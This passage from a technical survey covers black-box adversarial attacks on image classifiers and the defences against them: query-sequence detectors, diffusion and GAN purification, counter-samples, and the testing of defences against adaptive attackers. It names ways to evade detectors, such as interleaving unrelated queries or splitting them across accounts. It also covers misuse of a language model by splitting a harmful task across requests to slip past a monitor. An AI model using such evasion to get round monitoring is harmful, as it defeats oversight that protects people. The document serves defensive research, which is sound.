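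The two highest success rates were on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive Square Attack succeeded on 20% of images and QEBA, a label-only attack, on 18%. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks need fewer than ten queries on some images, and the detector does not classify a graph that small.

Ali and colleagues later found that this gap was much larger under the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 1% of images under an $\ell_2$ limit but on 32.5% under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, even though the detector flagged 98% of the queries. A high detection rate is therefore not enough against an attack that can succeed with the few answers it gets.

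Several simultaneous attacks could be harder for Grubbs's test to detect, because each large graph raises the average and the spread, which makes the others stand out less. To check this, Li, Zhang and colleagues ran four attacks at once on different images. The detector still caught 94% of the attack queries, with a false positive rate of 0.07%.

The graph method flagged 0.23% of frames from face videos, while Blacklight flagged 31.7% and PIHA 23.7%. The comparison may be unfair to Blacklight, since Li and colleagues, who designed it, measured 1.74% on face videos after removing exact duplicates. A camera that runs all day would be a harder test for the graph method. Each frame would link to an earlier one and add to the score, and only the shape of the graph could then prevent a false alarm. The service discards its graphs every 24 hours, which limits this growth but also deletes the record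 of any attack in progress.

### The angle between successive changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how similar the images are and look at how each query changes the one before. Their detector, GWAD (Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection), takes three consecutive queries, computes the two changes between them, and measures the cosine of the angle between those changes:

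$$\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1},\qquad \mathrm{DS}_i=\frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|\,\|\delta_i\|}.$$

This value, called delta similarity, is 1 if the second change continues in the same direction as the first, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and −1 if it goes in the opposite direction.

HopSkipJumpAttack spends about 96% of its queries on estimating gradients. To do this it sends $x+u_1$, $x+u_2$, $x+u_3$ and so on, where each $u$ is independent random noise. The image $x$ cancels out of the changes, leaving $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$. With thousands of pixel values, independent noise images all have nearly the same length $\ell$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Almost every term in the product of the two changes is therefore close to zero, except the one that contains $u_2$ twice:

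$$(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)\approx-\|u_2\|^2=-\ell^2.$$

Each change has length $\sqrt2\,\ell$, so

$$\mathrm{DS}\approx\frac{-\ell^2}{\sqrt2\,\ell\cdot\sqrt2\,\ell}=-\frac12.$$

NES sends each noise image together with its negative, so three consecutive queries might be $x+u_1$, $x-u_1$ and $x+u_2$. The changes are $-2u_1$, with length $2\ell$, and $u_1+u_2$, with length $\sqrt2\,\ell$. Their product is about $-2\ell^2$, which gives

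$$\mathrm{DS}\approx\frac{-2\ell^2}{2\ell\cdot\sqrt2\,\ell}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.707.$$

The next three queries, $x-u_1$, $x+u_2$ and $x-u_2$, give the same value. An attacker who sent all the positive noise images before the negative ones would produce −0.5 instead.

HopSkipJumpAttack also produces values of 1 and −1 because its binary searches for the decision boundary move back and forth along a straight line.

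Three unrelated photographs also give −0.5 on average, because the middle one is added in the first change and subtracted in the second, just as $u_2$ is. Park and colleagues measured an average of −0.494 for harmless CIFAR-10 queries. The average therefore cannot distinguish photographs from HopSkipJumpAttack's probes.

The cosines vary much less for random noise than for harmless queries. If the expected cosine is $\rho$ and the images have $d$ pixel values, random noise gives a standard deviation of roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values, this is 0.014 when $\rho = -0.5$ and 0.009 when $\rho = -0.707$. Park and colleagues report a variance of 0.148 for harmless queries, a standard deviation of 0.39. The cosines vary more for photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so photographs differ from each other in far fewer independent ways than noise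 images do. For example, a bright picture and a dark one differ almost everywhere.

### From angles to alarms

GWAD sorts the last 256 cosines into a histogram with 200 bins, each 0.01 wide, plus one bin for values of exactly 1. A network with about 540,000 weights then classifies the histogram as harmless or as one of six known attacks. For training, Park and colleagues ran each attack on ten images and took 150 histograms from each run. For the harmless class, they drew values from normal distributions with averages of 0 or −0.5 instead of using photographs.

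The detector transfers well between datasets because the histograms contain no information about what the pictures show. After training on CIFAR-10 attacks, it classified 97.3% of ImageNet histograms correctly, including the type of attack. When trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.4%, but it only confused one type of attack with another and still recognised every attack as an attack.

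The table shows detection rates for 100,000 attack queries on a CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Used to train GWAD | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Yes | 24.0% | 38.1% | 99.98% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Yes | 97.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| NES | Yes | 99.96% | 94.7% | 100% |
| QEBA | No | 96.5% | 96.8% | 100% |
| SurFree | No | 98.8% | 71.0% | 100% |

These detection rates depend a lot on how the testers set up the attacks. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Blacklight caught only 7% of SurFree's queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.8% here.

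Park and colleagues checked GWAD at random points during long attacks, when the histogram would usually have been full of attack queries. Filling it takes 258 queries, but SurFree needs only 167 on average to beat an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so it could succeed before the histogram is full. A shorter history might be enough, since with 16 queries GWAD still detected all HopSkipJumpAttack attacks and 99.4% of Sign-Flip attacks, although it identified the type of attack less accurately.

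### Video and still cameras

GWAD raised fewer false alarms than the similarity detectors on most harmless sequences, but still raised many on film frames.

| Harmless queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet images, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | – | 1.29% |
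| Heads in consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

PIHA has no result for the infrared pictures because it relies on hue, which greyscale images don't have.

The derivation of −0.5 suggests why film frames cause false alarms. If neither the camera nor the scene moves, each frame is the same picture plus fresh sensor noise. The frames then form the same sequence as an attack, $x+u_1$, $x+u_2$, $x+u_3$, and their cosines should also cluster tightly around −0.5. Movement and video compression disturb this pattern. A fixed security camera pointed at an empty corridor might therefore cause even more false alarms than the film frames, but Park and colleagues did not test one.

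### Attackers who know about GWAD

Park and colleagues tested GWAD against the adaptive attacks from 2023. The versions based on NES, HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA never succeeded, and the Square Attack version succeeded 5% of the time. Against Blacklight, the same four succeeded 75% to 98% of the time. These attacks were built to beat a different kind of detector. They search for a noise level that avoids similarity alarms, but multiplying all the noise by the same number leaves every cosine unchanged. Their failure is therefore little evidence of how GWAD would perform against an attacker who targets the cosines.

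Two further tests changed the noise in the attacker's probes. When the size of the noise varied randomly from probe to probe, GWAD still detected over 99% of the attacks. Shifting the average of the noise reduced the attacks' success more than it reduced detection. At the largest shift tested, the success rate fell to 61.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 10.2% for NES, while GWAD still detected every attack at shifts almost as large.

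Mixing unrelated pictures into the attack worked much better. GWAD's detection remained perfect with up to 1.5 unrelated pictures per attack query, fell to about 80% with two, and was nearly zero with ten. The cosine depends on only three consecutive queries, so an unrelated picture among them destroys the pattern. The attacker has to send more queries, however. Sign-OPT, another label-only attack, went from 2,221 queries to 7,095 when the attacker added 2.5 unrelated pictures per attack query.

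A busy service would cause the same mixing by accident if GWAD treated all customers' queries as one stream. To avoid this, the service would have to either track each account separately or group related queries first. Attackers can get around separate tracking by opening more accounts. Park and colleagues added a grouping step in a version called GWAD+. This step reduces each image to a 128-byte outline of its edges and passes the image on only if it resembles one of the last 100. Detection then stayed above 99% with ten harmless queries per attack query.

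The sorting step works by detecting similar queries, so an attacker might get past it by making the queries less alike. Park and colleagues do not report testing GWAD+ against the adaptive attacks from 2023. A memory of 100 images would also cover only about 0.03 seconds of traffic on a service receiving 300 million images a day, the figure cited for Facebook. Park and colleagues tried up to 1,000 images, which would cover about 0.3 seconds.

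GWAD failed most seriously against an ordinary attack outside its training set. Ali and colleagues ran an unmodified Square Attack, which succeeded on 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon=0.01$ and on over 99% at $\epsilon=0.05$. Nearly all the successes at the smaller budget also stayed within Park and colleagues' limit on total change. GWAD probably failed because Square Attack recolours blocks of pixels together instead of adding independent noise to each one, so the attack's cosines may scatter more like those of photographs.

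### Looking for a trend in the answers

The model's answers also form a sequence, and the defender can see the class probabilities even if customers receive only a label. During an attack, the probability of the original class tends to drift as the attacker makes progress, so each value helps predict the next. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses this drift to check the alarms of a similarity detector.

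The first phase works much like Blacklight, but it rounds pixel values to levels 80 brightness steps wide instead of 50, so queries can differ more and still match. The rounding is also partly random. For each query, every value has a small chance of moving up one level, at most 5% for CIFAR-10, so an attacker who tests the detector repeatedly gets inconsistent responses near the detection limit.

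When similar queries form a group of at least 15, the second phase examines their scores. It takes the class that the model predicted for the first image in the group and lists the probability of that class for every query, in order of arrival. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. If $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by $k$ places, the test computes

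$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

for $n$ queries and shifts of up to $h$ places. Without any serial correlation, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom. The detector raises an alarm if a value this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. If the test uses only a shift of one place, this takes a correlation of about 0.53 with 15 queries, or 0.31 with 50.

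The test should work best on attacks that move often, such as the Boundary Attack and the Square Attack. A long burst of independent probes around one image produces scores that vary randomly without drifting, and the trend appears only once the attacker moves. Lee and colleagues did not test NES, and they used the first 50 queries of each attack, so their results don't show how the detector would handle the long bursts later in HopSkipJumpAttack.

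### What the false positive rates count

In the main test, Lee and colleagues mixed 1,000 attack queries with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 stills from camera footage. They compared their detector with standard Blacklight and with a version of it they had tuned for accuracy. The results are averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: true positive rate | CIFAR-10: false positive rate | ImageNet: true positive rate | ImageNet: false positive rate |
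|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The two-phase detector's false positive rate averaged 6% on ImageNet and reached 9% in the test with the Boundary Attack, although the abstract gives 6% as the maximum.

It is unclear what these rates measure. The test's description defines the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, and the false positive rate as the share that don't. Those shares would add up to 100%, but 97% and 31% do not. The table more likely follows the usual definitions that Lee and colleagues give earlier, where the true positive rate is the share of attack queries flagged and the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries flagged.

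Even then, Blacklight's 42% false-alarm rate is surprising, because it would mean about 2,940 false alarms among the 7,000 harmless queries. Only 2,000 of those queries were camera stills, so even if it flagged all of them, Blacklight would also have flagged at least 940 of the 5,000 unrelated images, or 19%. Its designers measured 0.37% on a million ImageNet images. Either this version of Blacklight worked unusually badly or Lee and colleagues calculated the rate differently, so the size of their improvement is uncertain.

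If one query in eight comes from an attacker, a 6% false positive rate, as usually defined, would mean 420 false alarms alongside 1,000 real ones, so about 70% of alarms would be real. If one query in a thousand came from an attacker, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

The camera stills in this test arrived in shuffled order, which would have removed any trend in their scores. Lee and colleagues ran a better test with sequences of 50 images kept in their original order. On each dataset they used 100 attack sequences, 100 sequences of successive camera stills, 100 of noisy copies of one picture, and 100 of unrelated images. The two-phase detector flagged every attack and nothing else. Standard Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences too. The tuned version had no false alarms but missed about half the attacks. This is the best evidence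 that using the order of the answers improves detection over using similarity alone.

Lee and colleagues expect the scores of successive harmless frames to be independent, but with a real camera, a lorry slowly crossing the picture or fading evening light would make the scores drift. The Ljung-Box test would detect the drift without showing whether an attacker caused it, so harmless footage may trigger false alarms.

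Long recordings also give the test many chances to raise a false alarm. A camera that sends one frame per second produces 1,728 blocks of 50 frames a day. If the detector tested each block once, a 2.5% error rate would cause about 43 false alarms a day even if the scores did not drift. The detector may test much more often, because it sends a group of queries to the second phase each time a new query is added to the group.

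The evidence that the defense resists adaptive attacks is weak. Lee and colleagues tried the adaptive versions of HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack against the first phase alone, with 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. Zero successes in 20 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. The same attacks also failed against ordinary Blacklight on all the CIFAR-10 images, although in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues the attacks had beaten Blacklight on 82% and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The versions that Lee and colleagues ran therefore seem to have been much weaker.

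### Requests to language models

A person who wants a language model's help with a harmful task can split it into requests that each look harmless. The detectors for images would be little use here, because the requests may concern different subjects and so need not resemble each other, and they contain no random probes that would produce a telltale angle. Similarity could even be misleading, since an honest developer may send the same prompt thousands of times with only a name or a number changed.

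A monitor would have to judge the combined effect of the requests. The simplest way is to reread the whole history whenever a new request arrives, but the work grows quickly. For 50 requests, the monitor would read 1,275 in total instead of 50. A small model could do this reading with less computation. Alternatively, the monitor could keep a running summary, which takes less work than rereading but may leave out a detail that becomes important later.

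The difficulties with image detectors would remain. An attacker can split requests between accounts, spread them over weeks, or mix them with ordinary questions, so the service has to work out which requests belong together and how long to keep them. If misuse is rare, most alarms could again be false, so the service would need a second, more careful check before blocking anyone.

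## Answering from a synthetic look-alike of the input

Unlike a detector of query sequences, a look-alike defence can act on a single finished adversarial example. A generative model $T$, trained on clean images, turns the input $x$ into a similar image, and the service returns the classifier's output $f(T(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. Researchers call this adversarial purification.

The defence can fail because the look-alike keeps the attacker's perturbation, or because it loses details that determine the class, so that a cat comes out looking like a dog even when nobody is attacking. A more faithful copy makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely.

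### Encoding and decoding

The variational autoencoder (VAE) that Rajagopal and Nirmala proposed makes a look-alike in three steps.

1. An encoder network turns the image $x$ into two short lists of numbers, the means $\mu(x)$ and the standard deviations $\sigma(x)$.
2. The system draws a random code close to the means,

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

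3. A decoder network turns $z$ into an image, and the classifier labels it.

Training minimises $L=L_r+\beta L_{kl}$. The first term penalises differences between the decoder's output and the desired image. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that similar codes decode to similar images. Rajagopal and Nirmala wanted a small variance (a small $\sigma(x)$) so that the variants stay close to the original, but they did not say how small.

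The perturbation mostly disappears because the code is too short to represent it. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. If the code has 20 numbers, the output can vary in only about 20 independent directions around a given image, and a random perturbation would keep roughly $\sqrt{20/784}$, or 16%, of its length. An attacker who knows the VAE would look for a perturbation along those 20 directions.

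Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, tested an existing design called Defense-VAE, which learns from attacked images to reproduce the clean originals. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a PGD attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.3% to 0.7%, and Defense-VAE restored it to 97.3%. Adding a loss term that penalises the VAE whenever the classifier mislabels its output raised accuracy to 98.8%. However, they seem to have computed these attacks on the classifier alone. An attack on the VAE's codes cut accuracy to 44% for the original design and 39% for the improved one.

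A VAE needs little computation, since each look-alike takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder. It also reduces accuracy on digits only slightly. Under Morlock and Wang's single-pixel attack, accuracy was 99.8% without the VAE and 98.5% with it. These figures roughly indicate accuracy on clean images, because the attack hardly ever fools the classifier. The loss would probably be greater where classes look similar. Even among digits, 4s and 9s overlap in Morlock and Wang's plots, so a small random change in the code could turn one into the other.

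### Searching for the closest image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator $G$ learns to turn random codes into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make more realistic images. A GAN has no encoder, so Defense-GAN has to search for a code from which $G$ reproduces the input.

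1. It draws $R$ random starting codes.
2. From each one, it takes $L$ steps of gradient descent to make the generated image more like the input:

$$z_{l+1}=z_l-\eta_l\,\nabla_z\|G(z_l)-x\|_2^2.$$

3. It keeps the code $z^*$ with the smallest remaining difference, and the classifier labels $G(z^*)$.

The generator has only learned to produce clean images, so the closest image to the input that it can produce ideally looks like the input without the perturbation. The only randomness is in the starting codes, and several are needed because a single search often gets stuck at a poor match. On MNIST with 100 steps, accuracy on clean images was 70.4% with one start and 99.7% with twenty.

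The number of steps affects both kinds of failure. This table shows results on MNIST with ten starts, against a one-step transfer attack at $\epsilon=0.3$.

| Steps | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With too few steps, the look-alike may not show the right digit. More steps keep improving results on clean images, but after about 400 steps the search starts to reproduce parts of the adversarial perturbation. The best stopping point depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

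Defense-GAN did much worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With 400 steps, accuracy under the same attack was 51.3% at $\epsilon=0.3$ and 88.4% at $\epsilon=0.1$. The first figure is low partly because $\epsilon=0.3$ is a very large budget, and even people find many of the attacked pictures hard to recognise. The generator also loses details that the classifier relies on. With 200 steps, a classifier trained on the original pictures labelled 83.7% of the clean look-alikes correctly, compared with 91.5% for one trained on look-alikes.

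The search is slow, even for tiny greyscale images. With ten starts, 50 steps took 0.17 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. The time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 400 steps would take about 1.4 seconds and 1,600 about 5.4 seconds.

Samangouei and colleagues also used the remaining difference $\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2$ to detect attacks, since an image that the generator cannot reproduce well may be adversarial. Unlike stateful detection, this method needs only a single query. It works best when the search for $z^*$ uses many steps and starting points, and it has difficulty catching small perturbations without also flagging clean images. According to Morlock and Wang, a later attack that searched the generator's codes reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

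### Adding noise and then removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which starts this process from a noisy version of the input instead of pure noise. The defender can use an existing diffusion model and classifier without training either on adversarial examples.

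The first step adds noise up to a chosen time $t^*$, which lies between 0 (no noise) and 1 (practically nothing but noise):

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains, and it shrinks as $t^*$ grows. The second step removes the noise gradually. In the common version with 1,000 numbered time steps, the network estimates the noise $n_\theta(x_t,t)$ in the current image, and the system computes

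$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,n_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t\,\xi_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the part of $\bar\alpha_t$ that belongs to this one step, and $\xi_t$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The image at time 0 goes to the classifier.

For CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 brightness steps, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$. With the standard noise schedule, this adds to each pixel value noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps. They proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images get closer as the noise increases, and concluded that noise masks the perturbation.

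A simple calculation suggests that the perturbation is still present at $t^*=0.1$, which the proof does not rule out. A change of 8 steps in each of the 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 443 steps, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise along any single direction. Someone who knew the pattern could therefore easily detect it in the noisy image, so the defence depends on the denoising network to remove the pattern along with the noise.

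Both halves of the process are random, and removing the randomness from the denoising half lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 70.6% to 39.9%. In later tests with stronger attacks, DiffPure's robust accuracy was about 46%. It did well against weaker black-box attackers, keeping 85.4% accuracy under the Square Attack, compared with 0.3% for the bare classifier, and 89.6% on adversarial examples computed on the bare classifier.

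DiffPure runs the diffusion network once for each thousandth of $t^*$, so each query takes 100 passes at $t^*=0.1$. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out real-time uses. They also say the defence cannot handle changes to an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Faithful copies keep the perturbation

Nie and colleagues compared all three kinds of generator on photographs of faces. One classifier detected whether the person wore glasses, and another whether the person was smiling. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps.

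| Generator | Glasses, clean | Glasses, attacked | Smile, clean | Smile, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| GAN, search only | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| GAN, encoder then search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| Diffusion, $t^*=0.4$ | 93.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| Diffusion, $t^*=0.5$ | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

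The VAE in this test was a large modern one that reproduced faces well enough to preserve nearly all the clean accuracy, but it gave no protection. The two GAN versions with an encoder show the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack most directly. Both started from the same encoder's guess, and one then refined it with 500 steps of search. On glasses, the refinement raised clean accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 48.6 points.

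The comparison is somewhat unfair to generators that copy the input closely. To save computation, the attacker calculated gradients as if the generator returned its input unchanged. This approximation is most accurate for these generators, so the attack was probably weaker against diffusion than against the VAE.

### What happens to the perturbation

Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, found that, surprisingly, purified images were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. In one CIFAR-10 test, the $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image rose from about 1.15 before purification to 3.08 after it. The distance also rose when they skipped the initial noise, and when they used a denoising method with no randomness.

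Their explanation is that purification moves every image but brings neighbouring images closer together. Let $\omega$ stand for all the random draws in one run, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. For small perturbations,

$$T_\omega(x+\delta)\approx T_\omega(x)+J_\omega(x)\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $J_\omega(x)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The defence works if the clean image's own look-alike, $T_\omega(x)$, still has the right class and $J_\omega(x)$ shrinks the perturbation enough. The look-alike doesn't have to be close to $x$.

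Purification shrank a small region around an image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24 when the random draws were the same each time, but the outputs spread out to a radius of 3.28 when the draws were new each time. The draws therefore affect the look-alike far more than any change an attacker can make within the budget, which helps explain why attackers who don't know the draws have such difficulty.

The shrinking is uneven, though. Purification reduced a change to less than a quarter of its length in more than 90% of directions, but made it larger in 1.3% of them, or about 40 of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image. Attackers can find perturbations that survive purification. When Liu and Wei gave the attacker the random draws, successful perturbations kept 99% of their length on average, compared with 23% for random perturbations.

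### Choosing the noise level

The time $t^*$ sets the balance between the two failures. More noise makes the look-alike depend less on the perturbation, but also less on the picture. Nie and colleagues proved a limit on how far the look-alike can end up from the clean image. With high probability,

$$\|T(x+\delta)-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1+\gamma\,C_2,\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\!\beta(s)\,ds,$$

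where $\beta(s)$ is the rate at which the process adds noise at time $s$, $C_1$ depends mostly on the number of pixels, and $C_2$ on the denoising network. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, so a defender who wants the picture to survive should keep $t^*$ small. The formula is too loose to help choose a value. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, the middle term alone is more than 13, far above the distance of about 3 that Liu and Wei measured.

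Defenders have to find the noise level $t^*$ by testing. Raising it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 89.0%. As $t^*$ increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best value was about 0.075 for an $\ell_2$ attack, 0.1 for an $\ell_\infty$ attack and 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. (One sentence in the paper swaps the first two values, but the paper's other settings and its explanation fit this order.) The defender has to choose one level without knowing which attack will come.

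Larger pictures can tolerate more noise. At $t^*=0.4$, the level used for faces, the noise has a standard deviation of about 260 brightness steps, more than the whole brightness range. A pair of glasses is still recoverable because it covers many pixels, over which the noise averages out. The face pictures have 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so averaging over the same fraction of the picture reduces the noise eight times as much.

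Liu and Wei tested several noise levels against a PGD attacker who knew every random draw. A real attacker would know less, but this knowledge removes the protection that comes from randomness and leaves only the effect of the shrinking. "Length kept" is the share of a random perturbation's length that survives purification. The last two columns cover a version that skips the initial noise and applies the denoising steps directly to the input.

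| Denoising steps | Length kept | Robust accuracy | Length kept, no initial noise | Robust accuracy, no initial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.2% | 0.1% | 46.1% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 29.9% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 23.1% | 23.7% | 19.5% | 34.9% |
| 150 | 20.1% | 35.3% | 17.7% | 43.0% |
| 200 | 18.7% | 39.5% | 17.4% | 46.5% |
| 300 | 18.5% | 40.2% | 20.0% | 42.6% |

The usual setting of 100 steps seems too low by this measure. Doubling it improved robust accuracy by 12 to 16 points, but also doubled the computing time and reduced clean accuracy. The figures for 300 steps are less reliable because gradients through so many steps can become inaccurate and make an attack look weaker than it is.

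Skipping the initial noise helped at every level up to 300 steps. DiffPure's initial noise may therefore matter less than its denoising, at least when the attacker knows the random draws.

### Changes to diffusion purification since DiffPure

Some newer methods try to soften the trade-off instead of looking for one best noise level. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes an early idea, which was to add plenty of noise but guide the denoising towards the received image so that the look-alike keeps its content. This guidance could also restore the adversarial perturbation. Nie and colleagues had tried a different kind of sampler with an adjustable pull towards the received image, and it worked best when the pull was close to zero.

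Sample-specific noise injection, a 2025 method, chooses a separate noise level for every image. As *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) explains, it replaces the shared $t^*$ with a value $t(x)$ that depends on the diffusion model's score. The score is a vector that points toward more probable images under the model, and its length roughly indicates how unnatural the image is. Clean images can then get less noise and lose less detail. An attacker who knows the rule might look for a perturbation that keeps the score short, so that the image gets too little noise.

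DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples, but other designs train on them. The adversarial diffusion bridge model (2025) learns a path from noisy adversarial images back to the clean originals, so its denoising steps target the perturbation as well as the added noise. DAP, a defence for voice recognition, trains on adversarial recordings and runs the full denoising process on the recording it receives without adding noise first. The result sounds better than with DiffPure's approach but takes longer to compute, and the defender needs a large collection of adversarial audio. Training on attacks also gives up one of DiffPure's advantages, that it makes no assumptions about the attack.

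CLIPure (2025), which *TARO* (2026) cites among earlier methods, cleans the code that CLIP computes for an image instead of the image itself, so the classifier never needs a look-alike image. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into comparable codes and classifies an image by finding the description whose code is closest.

### Moving the input to mislead the attacker

In *Counter-Samples*, Bokobza and Mirsky (2024) also classify an altered version of each input. They use the classifier's gradients to move the input away from where a query attack is heading, rather than trying to remove the perturbation.

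1. The defender adds a little Gaussian noise to the query.
2. The classifier predicts a class $\hat y$ for the result $x^*$.
3. The defender changes $x^*$ so that it fits that class better, by taking a step of size $\alpha$ that reduces the classifier's error $\mathcal L$:

$$x^*\leftarrow x^*-\alpha\,\nabla_{x^*}\mathcal L\big(f(x^*),\hat y\big).$$

4. After $k$ rounds of steps 2 and 3, the classifier labels $x^*$, and the attacker receives those scores.

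The attacker learns how the model behaves at a point they did not choose, where the scores respond less to small changes in the input. The defender can also compute the step more efficiently than an attacker, using one exact gradient instead of the many queries an attacker needs to estimate it.

The table gives the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that failed within 10,000 queries at $\epsilon=0.05$. The last two attacks see only labels.

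| Attack | No defence | Noise alone | Counter-samples, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 11.3% | 47.4% |
| SimBA | 0% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.2% | 48.4% | 48.5% |
| Sign-OPT | 2.4% | 87.3% | 84.8% |

Counter-samples add a lot of protection against NES and the Square Attack, although the Square Attack still succeeded on more than half the images. They add almost no protection against label-only attacks, because the steps preserve the predicted label and only the noise can change it.

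Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.3%, while a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reached 67.8% in Nie and colleagues' tests. One gradient step worked nearly as well as ten. A gradient usually takes about three times as much computing as a prediction, so a query takes roughly four times as much computing with one step and about thirty times as much with ten. Even ten steps should usually take much less computing than running a diffusion model 100 times.

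Bokobza and Mirsky tested two ways of adapting the attack. Sending each query ten times and averaging the answers hardly helped, even with ten times as many queries in total. Larger steps helped much more. Making NES's steps ten times as long on CIFAR-10 cut its failure rate from 76.4% to 20.4%, slightly below the 21.5% for noise alone. On ImageNet, steps ten times as long made NES fail more often, so they concluded that the defence withstood larger steps. But an attacker could use steps only twice as long, which cut the failure rate from 65.8% to 38.3%.

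Counter-samples offer little protection against transfer attacks, which submit a finished adversarial example. If the classifier already gets the input wrong, $\hat y$ is the wrong class, and every step increases the classifier's confidence in that class. Only the added noise might push the image back across the decision boundary. A purifier can help against these attacks.

*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path* (2024) combines the two approaches. It pushes the image in the direction opposite to an attack while a diffusion model removes the noise, which moves the image further from the decision boundary than ordinary denoising would.

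## Testing look-alike defences against attackers who know them

When an attack on a look-alike defence fails, it can be hard to tell whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak. The attacker has to compute gradients through a generator that may run a neural network a hundred times, with fresh noise at each step. The 2022 DiffPure paper reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later teams tested DiffPure at the same perturbation budget and measured between 10% and 74%, depending on how they computed gradients, which attack they ran and how many tries they allowed.

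### The order of a test

A careful test goes roughly as follows.

1. State the threat model. This includes the budget, whether the attacker has the weights of both generator and classifier, and how often the attacker may submit the same image.
2. Attack the generator and the classifier as one system. An attack computed on the classifier alone is only a transfer attack.
3. Obtain a usable gradient of the whole system and check it. With the random draws held fixed, a tiny step along the gradient should change the score by about the predicted amount.
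4. Average the gradient over random draws (expectation over transformation), and keep increasing the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling.
5. Add transfer attacks and query attacks, which don't need a gradient through the defence.
6. Increase the number of steps, and then the budget, and check that robust accuracy falls as it should.
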